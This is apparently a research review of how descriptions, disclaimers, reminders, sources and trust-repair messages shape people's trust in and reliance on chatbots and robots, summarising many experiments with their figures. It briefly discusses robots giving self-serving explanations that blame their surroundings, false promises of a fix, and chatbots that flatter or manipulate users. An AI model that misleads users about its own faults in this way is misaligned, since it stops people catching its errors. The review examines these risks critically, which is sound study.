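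A negative description of the AI did little to change such beliefs. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, 64 people tried to identify letters that flashed up for a twentieth of a second. Some of them read that the AI had made earlier users perform worse and was "unreliable" and "risky". People estimated that they would get, or had got, 142 of 200 letters right with the AI and 130 without it, averaged over both descriptions and over estimates made before and after the task. With the AI, they were actually only 0.7 percentage points more accurate and 7 milliseconds faster.

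Part of the reason may be that people had not taken in what they read. In an online follow-up, 90 people read only the negative description, and about half of them had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. This group no longer expected to get significantly more letters right with the AI. They still expected to be faster with it and to do better overall, though by less than the others did.

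A modest description did lower expectations in Morabito and colleagues' experiment. The two results are compatible because the comparisons were different. People find it easy to believe that one chatbot is worse than another, and well-known products support the idea. They may find it much harder to believe that an AI would make a simple task more difficult. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* quotes participants who said that AI generally helps, so this one would too.

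Raised expectations do not always affect people's judgement afterwards. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. The students rated their expected performance at about 5.6 out of 7 when they believed an AI was steering the cursor and 3.6 when they did not. But this belief had no significant effect on their speed, their accuracy, how demanding they found the task or how usable they found the mouse. In interviews, none suspected a trick, and some still called the supposedly AI-assisted mouse "smoother" or "faster".

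With so few people, the study could have missed a small effect. But it makes sense that expectations would affect people's judgment of a mouse less than their judgment of a chatbot, because they have used mice for years and see at once whether a click has hit its target.

With a chatbot, a description can also change how the software responds. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 310 people talk for about half an hour with a chatbot for mental health support. They told some that it cared about its users, some that it would try to manipulate them, and the rest that it had no motives. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told that it was caring believed this, but only 44% of those told that it was manipulative did. Those told that it was caring rated its mental health advice as more effective. They also wrote to it more warmly and got warmer replies, and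 the difference grew as the conversation went on. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect real differences in the conversations, even though the groups being compared used the same software. The effects were stronger with GPT-3, a language model, than with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules.

### Star ratings and leaderboards

Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, offered people a choice between two chatbots. One had five stars for performance and a poor energy label, and the other had three stars and a good energy label. Both were the same model, GPT-4o mini. Of the 173 people who saw the energy labels, 68 chose the three-star version. They were less satisfied with their chatbot than those who chose the five-star version (a median of 5.33 against 6.00 on a seven-point scale) and rated its quality lower (5.00 against 5.33). Both groups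 wrote a similar number of prompts, of similar length. Because people picked their own version, those who cared about energy use may have been harder to please. Random assignment, as in Morabito and colleagues' experiment, avoids this problem.

When users know the name of the model they are rating, their ratings therefore partly reflect its reputation. This applies to satisfaction surveys, in-app ratings, and employers' polls on whether staff prefer a new system to the old one. Morabito and colleagues warn companies that overselling may reduce satisfaction later, and their oversold group did become less favourable. But they also report that this group finished with the higher ratings. If so, a vendor who cares only about the final score still has a reason to exaggerate.

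They extend the criticism to public leaderboards built on users' preferences, such as Chatbot Arena, but their experiment supports this less well. Chatbot Arena shows people two models' answers to the same prompt side by side and hides the models' names until they have voted. Voters can therefore compare the answers directly, and they have not seen a landing page for either model. Voters' expectations can affect the vote only if they recognise a model from its answers.

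Hiding model names matters for automated judges too. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) put true and false model names on texts and asked language models to judge them. The name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whoever had written the text, and false names shifted preferences by up to 50 percentage points. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* tested whether judges favour their own answers more when they can see true names. The judges favoured their own answers slightly less, but the change was significant for only one judge in eight. Hiding names is a good precaution against the effects of reputation, but it does not stop a judge from preferring a familiar style.

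Where hiding the model's name is impractical, Morabito and colleagues propose asking people what they expect before they use a model, so that analysts can adjust the ratings for those expectations. This would work well in an experiment that assigns descriptions at random. Outside such an experiment, good models tend to have good reputations, so adjusting for expectations could remove some of the real difference in quality along with the effect of the advertising. A company that wants to know whether a new model is better could instead give it to some users at random, without announcing the change, and score the work those users produce.

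## Warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes

ChatGPT and Gemini users see a line such as "AI can make mistakes" on the chat screen, even if they never see a page that ranks the model. This kind of warning is the most common disclosure of a language model's limitations, and one of the least informative, because it gives no error rate and doesn't identify any kind of question on which the model fails.

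Most people also already know that chatbots can make mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. They found that 70% thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never did. Among the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked its output at least some of the time. People may check less than they say. In addition, 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious, which won't catch a plausible mistake. Some had checked at first but stopped once they trusted the tool.

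Such a warning, like the general one in the tissue-sample experiments, can at best prompt people to look more closely. Respondents to Kelley and colleagues' survey preferred phrases such as "double-check for accuracy" to statements that AI makes mistakes, and some wanted to know how to check or which topics were more reliable. The survey did not test whether any wording changes what people do. Kelley and colleagues, three of whom work for Google, also recommend telling users that the tools keep improving. Respondents liked this message, but it doesn't help users decide what to check.

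### A reminder to verify

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured how a fixed reminder affects reliance. They recruited 400 people in the United States and gave each two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each person also estimated how many chickpeas were in one photographed jar and how many jellybeans were in another. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers prepared the advice in advance and chose good and bad advice equally often.

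About 100 people saw the advice alone. Another 100 saw it followed by a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third group saw the advice with highlighting on words the model had given a low probability, in strong red where the probability was below about 37%. The fourth group read an argument that never stated the answer, so they had to work out which option it supported or do the last step of the calculation themselves.

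Few people copy an estimate exactly, so for the jars Bo and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advised estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 300, reads advice of 500 and settles on 400 has a weight of 0.5. In the table, people count as following advice about the jars if their weight was above 0.5, and advice about the logic questions if they switched to the recommended option. The table leaves out cases where a person's first answer already agreed with the advice. For the jars, advice is "good" if it was closer to the truth than the person's own guess.

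| | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: advice alone | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Logic: with reminder | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Logic: with highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Logic: answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| Jars: advice alone | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Jars: with reminder | 74% | 53% | 21 |
| Jars: with highlighting | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Jars: answer withheld | 45% | 45% | 0 |

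On the logic questions, the reminder reduced over-reliance, as people followed 44% of the bad advice with it and 56% without it (p = 0.05). Under-reliance did not increase. People rejected 29% of the good advice with the reminder and 34% without it, which was not a significant difference. The researchers measured appropriate reliance as the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice. This ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04), so the reminder seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad. Highlighting and withholding the answer cut over-reliance further. People also followed less of the good advice with these versions, though neither drop was significant, and neither version significantly improved the ratio.

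In the jar task, the reminder led people to give the advice less weight on average (p = 0.03), but it barely changed the difference in weight between good and bad advice. If only near-complete adoption counts as following the advice, the reminder reduced over-reliance from 32% to 21% (p = 0.02), while adoption of good advice fell from 47% to 39% (not significant).

Bo and colleagues suggest that the length and detail of the jar advice discouraged some people from reading it closely. Another possible reason is that a careful reader can check an argument against the text of a logic question but can't check an estimate of the chickpeas in a jar by counting them, because some are hidden behind others.

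The evidence for the good result on the logic questions is weak. Each person answered only two of them, and this was the only significant result among the 12 comparisons of the ratio across both tasks. People who saw the reminder also spent about as long on the advice as people who didn't, so it isn't clear that they checked anything.

The reminder also did not significantly improve final scores. Bo and colleagues counted a switch from one wrong option to another as over-reliance, and people had started with the wrong answer 64% of the time, so many who resisted bad advice kept their own wrong answer. Resisting it may still have spared them some false confidence. The reminder group was the only one in which people's confidence rose less after they followed bad advice than after they followed good advice.

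An earlier classroom experiment suggested that reminders reduce the harm from bad advice. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave students in a university database course a GPT-4 tutor, and 199 of them completed the assignment. About half saw a reminder in the tutor's replies. The tutor often explained the first question badly, and students' scores on that question fell after they used the tutor, by 0.05 of a mark with the reminder and 0.14 without it (p = 0.06). When most of the advice is bad, anyone who uses less of it will do better, so this result doesn't show whether the students recognised the bad parts. Ratings of trust in the tutor did not differ significantly between the groups.

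### Explaining the risks of health advice

A longer warning can describe the mistakes a chatbot might make. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared the usual one-line warning with a set of risk cards. Their preregistered experiment on health information involved 500 adults in the United States. The 116 people in the comparison group saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chat. The other 384 first read cards that each named and explained a risk, showed a sample health conversation, and explained what was wrong with the reply.

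The cards came in four versions. Two drew on a general list of the risks of language models and two on a list specific to health. One version of each kind also had cards explaining what causes the risks, for instance that a model generates text by probability and that people often can't trace its claims to a source. Everyone then read the same five scripted conversations, on subjects from diabetes to loneliness, and answered questions about trust and confidence. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

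| Comparison | Trust in language models for health information | Confidence in deciding when to use them |
|---|---|---|
| Any risk cards instead of the usual line | −0.45 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Health risks instead of general risks | −0.26 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Mechanism explained as well | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.06 (not significant) |

Average trust fell from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Making the risks specific to health lowered trust further, although the general cards also used health conversations as examples. Explaining the mechanism may have had a small effect on trust (p = 0.071). Nothing made people more confident about when to use a language model, and their confidence was already high, at 3.97 out of 5 with the usual line and 3.85 with the cards.

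The loss of trust was broad. People rated the models as less competent and less honest, and were less willing to follow their advice or share personal details. Zhou and colleagues also asked how comfortable people would feel using a language model or a traditional search engine for each of five purposes. The cards shifted people towards search for medical questions and for help with living with a condition or impairment, but there was no significant shift for therapeutic support, companionship or lifestyle advice. People preferred the chatbot for companionship whatever they had read, which is unsurprising because a search engine provides a list of web pages rather than a conversation.

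Zhou and colleagues say the cards correct misplaced trust. Their best evidence comes from the people who did worst on a two-question test of AI knowledge. These people trusted the models most when they saw only the usual line, and the cards brought their trust closer to everyone else's. But the main outcomes are all attitudes, and nobody had to accept or reject health advice. The researchers also did not measure the advice's accuracy, so the drop in trust may not be an improvement. Every group saw some kind of warning, so the experiment can't show what effect the usual line has by itself.

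The confidence question has a similar problem, because people can be confident about when to use a chatbot and still be wrong. A fall in confidence would be an improvement for someone who had been too sure of their judgement. In exploratory analyses, only people with more AI knowledge seemed to gain confidence from the cards, while people who dislike analytical thinking lost some.

The written comments show why lower trust may not lead to better decisions. Many participants concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. Others doubted that the examples applied to them. One wrote, "This AI gives substantially worse responses than any I have used." A warning based on published lists of risks may describe failures that people no longer see in the models they use, and those people may then discount the rest of the warning.

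### Sources and contradictions

A fixed warning is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, but a cue tied to a particular answer can differ between the two. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, and people never learned which. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The last column averages people's scores over the right and wrong answers.

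| Added to the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The researchers deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so people who saw only Theta's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources without an explanation increased agreement with right answers by about 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10. Unlike Bo and colleagues' participants, these people did not answer alone first, so some of their agreement with Theta was coincidence, though the amount shouldn't differ much between the versions.

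Sources reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, which is unusual for a cue, but over-reliance remained high. They had this effect even though 189 of the 308 people never opened one. Among people who opened a source for a wrong chatbot answer, 37.0% got the question right, compared with 24.2% of those who didn't. The people who opened sources may have been more careful anyway.

Kim and colleagues also used only real, relevant sources, which a chatbot can't be relied on to provide. Even so, adding sources to a wrong answer raised people's confidence in their own answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. With poor sources, people who never open the links might become surer of a mistake.

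Some wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them. When asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Even with such evidence on the screen, people agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, which had arisen by chance, so differences between the questions could account for some of this gap.

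Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, built a browser tool in which a second language model reads each chatbot reply and flags possible problems, such as invented facts, overconfidence or flattery, highlighting the passage where it can. Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried it for two weeks in their ordinary conversations. Nearly all said they had become more aware of possible harms, but this did not necessarily lead to visible changes in how they used chatbots. Because the flags can be wrong, users also have to decide when to rely on them.

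### The same line every day

People tend to stop noticing a warning they see all the time. Researchers call this *habituation*, and much of the evidence for it comes from computer security. Anderson, Vance and colleagues described it in "From Warning to Wallpaper" (2016). *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites that paper and presents an interface that exposes manipulation by chatbots. Elangovan and colleagues draw on the same research in their design, which tries to avoid vague or generic warnings because people may learn to ignore them.

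The experiments on chatbot warnings have hardly tested this. The people who answered logic questions and guessed at the contents of jars saw the reminder four times in about ten minutes, and Zhou and colleagues showed participants their cards only once. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed reminder to work best on new or occasional users, and suggest showing it only when errors are especially likely. Users would then see it less often, and its appearance would indicate that the answer beside it was more likely to be wrong. But drivers in the on-road study forgot limits they had read about and never encountered, so a single warning at the start isn't enough either.

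Making a disclaimer more prominent may not help. In *The Transparency Trap*, a survey of only 52 people, putting the disclaimer in bold or at the top of the text made no significant difference to how much people said it influenced them. These ratings are hard to trust, however, because people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 on a five-point scale even when there was no disclaimer, and between 3.23 and 3.40 when there was one.

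Warnings on the chat screen have become standard, but warnings within the answers have become rare, at least on medical questions. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released from 2022 to 2025 on 500 patient questions, each asked three times, and counted the replies that included a disclaimer that the model was not a medical professional or that its answer could not replace professional advice. The share fell from 26.3% for the single 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models.

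They also asked models to interpret mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and reported that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure does not match their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a disclaimer for 68.8% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images, while the other three models from 2025 gave almost none. A simple average of the four is about 10%. Disclaimers did become less common, but for images the decline depends heavily on which company made the model.

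These counts exclude advice to see a doctor, which Sharma and colleagues did not treat as a disclaimer. They also exclude the warning on the chat screen, because the researchers accessed the models through programming interfaces (APIs). A patient using an ordinary chatbot may therefore see more caution than these counts reflect.

The remaining disclaimers were less common on some of the topics where a mistake would be most dangerous. Across all the models, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, but only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about drug safety and interactions. For images, the more accurate models gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Newer models tend to be more accurate and to give fewer disclaimers, so the two may have changed together, and a lack of disclaimers may not be a useful sign of reliability.

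Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. Patients who see one in every answer would likely get used to it and pay less attention. From the adapted wording, they would learn how much harm a mistake could do, but not how likely the answer is to be wrong. Someone who asks whether two drugs are safe together, for example, needs to know both.

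## How reliance changes after errors, and what apologies and promises do

Many people learn about a chatbot's mistakes by catching one, whatever warning appears on the screen. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland. They asked those who used language models how *hallucinations*, meaning plausible but false outputs, had affected their trust. Of these users, 49% reported no change, 20% a small drop and 31% a large one.

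Unchanged trust is hard to interpret because people who already expected errors had no reason to change their minds. Some of the large drops in trust came from the survey itself, which showed an example of a hallucination. One person wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Surveys like this depend on memory, but experiments can track people's expectations and choices from one answer to the next.

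### One assistant for three tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 adults in the United States use the same simulated assistant for three tasks. Participants judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures, with ten items per task and the tasks in random order. The assistant was scripted to be right on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the travel items and 90% of the picture items. For each item, participants either answered themselves or delegated the item to the AI. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

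People did not foresee where the assistant would be weak. Their starting expectations did not differ significantly across the three tasks, after adjusting for how they had rated the assistant at the end of the previous task. People who were generally more ready to trust automation started with higher expectations, by 8.4 points for each extra point on a five-point scale.

Biswas and colleagues compared each change in expectation with the change that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would require:

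change in expectation = (outcome − current expectation) / (*n* + *t*)

The outcome is 100 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. *t* counts the answers seen so far, including this one, and *n* is how many earlier cases the starting expectation counts as, as in the speed-dating illustration. If someone starts at 70% with *n* = 9, their expectation should fall 7 points if the first answer is wrong and rise 3 points if it is right. An error should therefore lower a hopeful user's expectation more than a success raises it, even if the user is perfectly rational.

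In the experiment, people changed their expectations in the right direction but by only about half the required amount (a slope of 0.52, where 1 would be a full adjustment). In the example, the drop would be about 3.6 points and the rise about 1.6. The researchers calculated *n* by asking each person what they would expect if the AI's next answer were right and what they would expect if it were wrong. Many people's answers were inconsistent, and the strictest quality check left 3,430 updates from 7,200 trials. Looser checks gave similar slopes, but noise in the hypothetical answers could still explain some of the shortfall.

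Such slow learning may be compatible with *algorithm aversion*, a term Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues introduced in 2015 for people's tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them err. People's expectations of an AI can change by a different amount than their choices about using it. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, expecting the AI's accuracy to be ten points higher raised the odds of delegating by only about a fifth. People who were more confident in their own ability delegated less, even when they expected the same accuracy from the AI.

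Errors on one task could also affect how people approach the next. People who ended a task with an expectation ten points higher began the next one about three points higher, which Biswas and colleagues interpret as beliefs carrying over. However, some people may have been more optimistic throughout. Within each person, the carry-over was only 0.4 points and no longer significant. This check is weak because each person changed task only twice.

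The random order of the tasks provides better evidence. Each ten-point increase in the AI's actual accuracy on one task raised people's starting expectation on the next by about 0.9 points. People who had just seen seven errors in ten answers therefore began the next task with expectations only about five points lower than people who had seen one error in ten. Biswas and colleagues did not test whether this reduced delegation. If expectations affected delegation as they did elsewhere in the experiment, the five-point difference would have lowered delegation by at most about two percentage points.

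Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational. That seems too strict, since an assistant that does badly at one task may well be a poor assistant in general. A separate accuracy figure for each task would help these users more, because they could learn almost nothing about how the assistant handled pictures from their experience with it on grammar. The researchers recommend such figures but did not test them.

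Bad results from one algorithm can also make people less willing to use unrelated ones, according to an experiment by Benjamin Richardson and colleagues that Biswas and colleagues cite.

### Trust after one problem and reliance on the next

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether people's ratings of their trust in an AI predicted what they did next. Participants worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. For each problem, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, answered again, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Some participants were graduates answering school science questions, which they got right 67% of the time without help. Others were doctors, who chose among four diagnoses and were right 74% of the time.

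The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason report correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and switching to the AI's answer. The correlations are based on averages at each trust level, so they exaggerate how well trust predicts a single decision. They also combine changes in one person's trust with lasting differences between people.

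The researchers then adapted the interface to the trust ratings. When trust was below 5, people saw a short argument for the AI's answer, which reduced under-reliance. When it was above 8, they saw reasons why the answer might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance. Both changes worked better than showing the same kind of text every time. A forced ten-second pause at high trust also reduced over-reliance. At low trust, a false ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" made little difference.

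The approach also worked with a real language model, a small version of Llama 3.1. The table compares 30 people who saw the same interface throughout with 30 whose interface adapted to their trust.

| | Same interface | Adapted interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final answers when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

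These comparisons may not be entirely fair, because they cover only the moments when trust was low or high, and the adapted interface could itself have changed who reached those levels and when. The method also requires a trust rating after every problem. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the history of each session instead, their best estimates correlated with people's ratings at only 0.51.

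Whether low trust was a mistake also matters. One of the simulated AIs was right on 64% of the science questions, slightly less often than people working alone, so its users had some reason to doubt it. The supporting arguments still improved their decisions, probably not just by making them follow the AI more, since it was no more accurate than they were. However, these arguments appeared whether the AI's answer was right or wrong. A company that wanted people to use its product more could adopt only the part of this design that raises low trust, without the part that questions high trust.

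### Earnings estimates for gig drivers

In the science task, people learned within seconds whether the AI had been right. Gig drivers for platforms such as Uber and DoorDash have a harder time judging an earnings forecast, because their daily earnings vary even if the forecast is good on average. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 drivers a tool that recommended working hours and estimated what they would earn. The study covered seven days of use, and 33 drivers completed it.

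The basic version showed one figure for the week and one for each hour. The second gave daily totals instead of the weekly one. The third added a range from a pessimistic to an optimistic figure. The fourth showed the same ranges with more cautious wording, describing what "a driver" would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn.

| Version | Trust before use (1 to 5) | Trust during use | Trust at the end | Still relying the next day |
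|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3.34 | 3.16 | 3.59 | 32% |
| Daily totals | 3.63 | 3.08 | 3.27 | 60% |
| Ranges | 4.18 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 50% |
| Ranges with cautious wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 3.21 | 59% |

The last three columns are estimates for drivers who had earned less than the tool's figure. Chen and colleagues counted drivers as still relying on the tool if they planned to use it at least as much the next day and then completed the next day's survey.

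Before using the tool, drivers who saw ranges without the cautious wording trusted it significantly more than those who saw the basic version. Chen and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a range shows how wrong the estimate might be. The difference was no longer significant during use and had disappeared by the end. Reliance was significantly higher with daily totals and with cautiously worded ranges than with the basic version, even though trust during use was lowest in those two groups.

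A range may help because it changes what counts as an error. A driver's earnings of $90 would fall short of an estimate of $110 but within a range of "$80 to $140". The tool's ranges ran from the 10th to the 90th percentile of past earnings, so even if they were accurate, earnings should fall outside them about one time in five. But people don't always judge the tool by the whole range. The researchers interviewed four drivers who were given ranges, and three said they paid more attention to the optimistic figure than the average at least some of the time. One of these three also lost trust because the pessimistic figure seemed too low.

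Drivers' reliance on the tool depended more on whether they felt its earnings estimate had come true than on how much they trusted it. At the same level of trust, about 63% of drivers who felt they had earned at least the estimated amount still relied on the tool, compared with 41% of those who felt they had earned less. Trust had no significant additional effect. This fits the expectation-confirmation model, in which people keep using a product that meets their expectations.

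With about 13 drivers per version and many comparisons, the differences between versions could easily be due to chance. The study also did not establish whether following the schedule increased drivers' earnings, so relying on it more was not necessarily good for them.

### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

A system can also use words to respond to a failure. Esterwood and Robert (2022) describe four usual forms of trust repair. In the examples below, a warehouse robot has fetched the wrong box.

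| Repair | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | Expresses regret | "I'm sorry I brought the wrong box." |
| Denial | Rejects responsibility | "I brought the box you asked for." |
| Explanation | Gives a cause | "I misread the label because the light was poor." |
| Promise | Commits to doing better | "I'll bring the right box next time." |

Apologies, explanations and promises overlap in practice. In *AI Apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) list 12 components of an apology, including an explanation and a commitment to reform. They trace research on apologies by AI to work on service robots by Lee and colleagues in 2010, which treated an apology as a way to limit the damage from a breakdown.

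Harland and colleagues also note that an apology can soothe the person affected and can inform them about what went wrong and what to expect in future. Only the information can help with calibration. A worker who hears that the robot misreads labels in poor light has received a limitation disclosure, though a late one, and now knows to check the boxes it fetches from dark aisles, which they would not learn from "sorry" alone.

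Evidence on whether apologies restore trust is mixed. In *Having The Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert count three robot studies in which apologies restored trust and three in which they did not. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies in which the robot accepts blame can improve trust more than denials, and in some conditions a denial leaves trust lower than no repair attempt.

The explanation that best restores trust may also not be the accurate one. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot had departed from a person's directions. The explanation that restored the most trust blamed external factors. A developer who chose explanations by their effect on trust would have the robot blame its surroundings whether or not they were at fault, and users would learn nothing about the robot's own faults.

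### Repeated failures and broken promises

Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, studied how well apologies, denials, explanations and promises repair trust when a robot co-worker keeps failing. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) summarises the results. After three failures, none of the four had fully restored people's ratings of the robot's ability or integrity. Over repeated failures, apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials consistently did worst.

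In a University of Michigan announcement, Esterwood warned that a robot should master a new task before trying to repair trust, or it may lose trust for good. Webb and colleagues suggest a less pessimistic explanation, that the robot kept failing before trust had time to recover.

It is also partly desirable that ratings of ability did not fully recover. A robot that has failed three times at the same job is probably worse at it than people first assumed, so full recovery would have been a sign of poor calibration. The lower ratings become a problem if the robot has since improved. Esterwood points out that people may not give an improved robot another chance, in which case its better performance would not help its reputation.

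Promises carry a particular risk if the robot fails again. Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, in *Robot Broken Promise?*, tested apologies with added warnings or promises in an online study where a robot's words repeatedly failed to match its other signals. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, report that trust dropped more when a robot promised to improve and then failed again than when it had not responded to its failure. Promises can still work in the short term. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite another experiment in which a promise raised trust more than an explanation did.

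When a robot promises to improve and then fails again, trust can drop more than it would have without the promise and still end up no lower. Suppose a robot succeeds 75% of the time, and a real fix would raise this to 95%. Someone who hears the robot promise a fix, and thinks the fix is equally likely to be real or not, should expect 85%. If the robot fails again, the chance that the fix was real falls from one in two to one in six, and the expected success rate falls to about 78%. Someone who knew the robot's record and heard no promise would still expect 75%. Expectations drop by seven points only because the promise had first raised them by ten. In practice, trust may fall further, because people may also conclude that the robot is dishonest.

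If the promised fix is not real, the promise does a different kind of harm, because people rely on the robot as though it succeeded 85% of the time when the true figure is 75%. They discover this only if they notice the next failure.

Tabatabaei and colleagues tested how people respond when a robot acknowledges a failure. In a laboratory, 54 people each solved six shape puzzles with a one-armed robot, which failed during the second, fourth and sixth. Each time, it either froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. The robot responded differently to each failure. Once it showed no sign of having noticed, once it apologised and admitted that something might have gone wrong, and once it apologised, named the fault and corrected it where needed.

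Average trust in the robot fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first failure and did not change significantly after the next two. Trust did not differ significantly between repeated and new failures, although the paper's abstract reports that it fell less when the failure was the same. People trusted the robot more if it had acknowledged a misplaced piece or a failed grasp, but acknowledging the freeze made no significant difference. A vague acknowledgment worked about as well as an exact one, even though the robot left the person to fix the problem.

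Some of this extra trust was justified, since a robot that reports a failed grasp needs less watching than one that continues without reporting it. But each participant saw all three reactions from the same robot, which reported some failures and not others. Participants' ratings rose and fell with its latest reaction, even though its tendency to fail stayed the same. Anyone who watched less closely after the robot reported a failure could have missed the next unreported one.

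### Warning before a failure or explaining it afterwards

An explanation can restore trust without preventing the initial loss. Webb and colleagues had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that at one point refused to come when called. Half saw the message "I'm busy," while the others read that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. In both versions, it returned after 30 seconds.

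| Trust from 1 to 10 | Before the refusal | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| With an explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Trust fell sharply in both groups but recovered almost completely in the group that received the explanation. On a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, scores fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and 5.79 with it. Only the first drop was significant, but the drops were too similar to provide much evidence that the explanation helped.

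The recovery was deserved because the robot really was helping someone and did come back. People who had read only "I'm busy" ended up trusting it too little. But the players could not confirm the reason, and a false one might have worked just as well. The robot also refused only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether the explanation would keep working after repeated refusals.

In Kraus and colleagues' car simulator, by contrast, drivers who had learned about a possible malfunction in advance lost almost no trust when it happened, unlike the uninformed drivers. The two studies suggest that advance information can prevent a drop in trust, while an explanation given at the time of the failure mainly helps trust recover. The comparison is rough, because a car pulling over safely is a very different failure from a robot refusing to help during a fire, and the informed drivers had also practised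 the stop.

A general warning may not protect trust in the same way. Tabatabaei and colleagues told all participants that the robot might occasionally make minor errors. After one faultless puzzle, participants still rated their trust at 6.66 out of 7, which suggests that one good performance had outweighed the warning. Trust then fell by almost a point at the first failure. Because everyone had been warned, the experiment cannot show whether the warning reduced the drop.

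These studies measured how people rated a robot or car, so they don't show whether people would have relied on it appropriately. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment that did measure behaviour. In a simulated emergency, the timing of a robot's attempt to repair trust affected how many people followed it out of a building. Whether following it was wise depended on its ability to find the exit, which an apology does not improve.

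For an overseer, catching the error matters more than preventing a drop in trust. An advance statement about when a system fails can prompt someone to check the output that turns out to be wrong. A message after the failure comes too late for that, and it helps with the next failure only if it describes the conditions under which the problem will recur. The puzzle robot's explanation that it "didn't fully close" its gripper accounted for the piece it had just failed to pick up, but did not indicate which piece it would miss next.

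## Controllers told when automation is likely to fail, and overseers of AI agents

The puzzle robot failed on half of its puzzles, so its partners soon had some idea of what to expect. An overseer, however, may wait weeks for a system's first failure and has little to learn from until then.

Overseers also have less to prompt them to check an AI's work than people taking its advice do. Someone who has already answered a question notices when an AI gives a different answer, but an overseer usually has no answer of their own to compare. The system does the work, the overseer often has other tasks, and intervening is rarely the right response.

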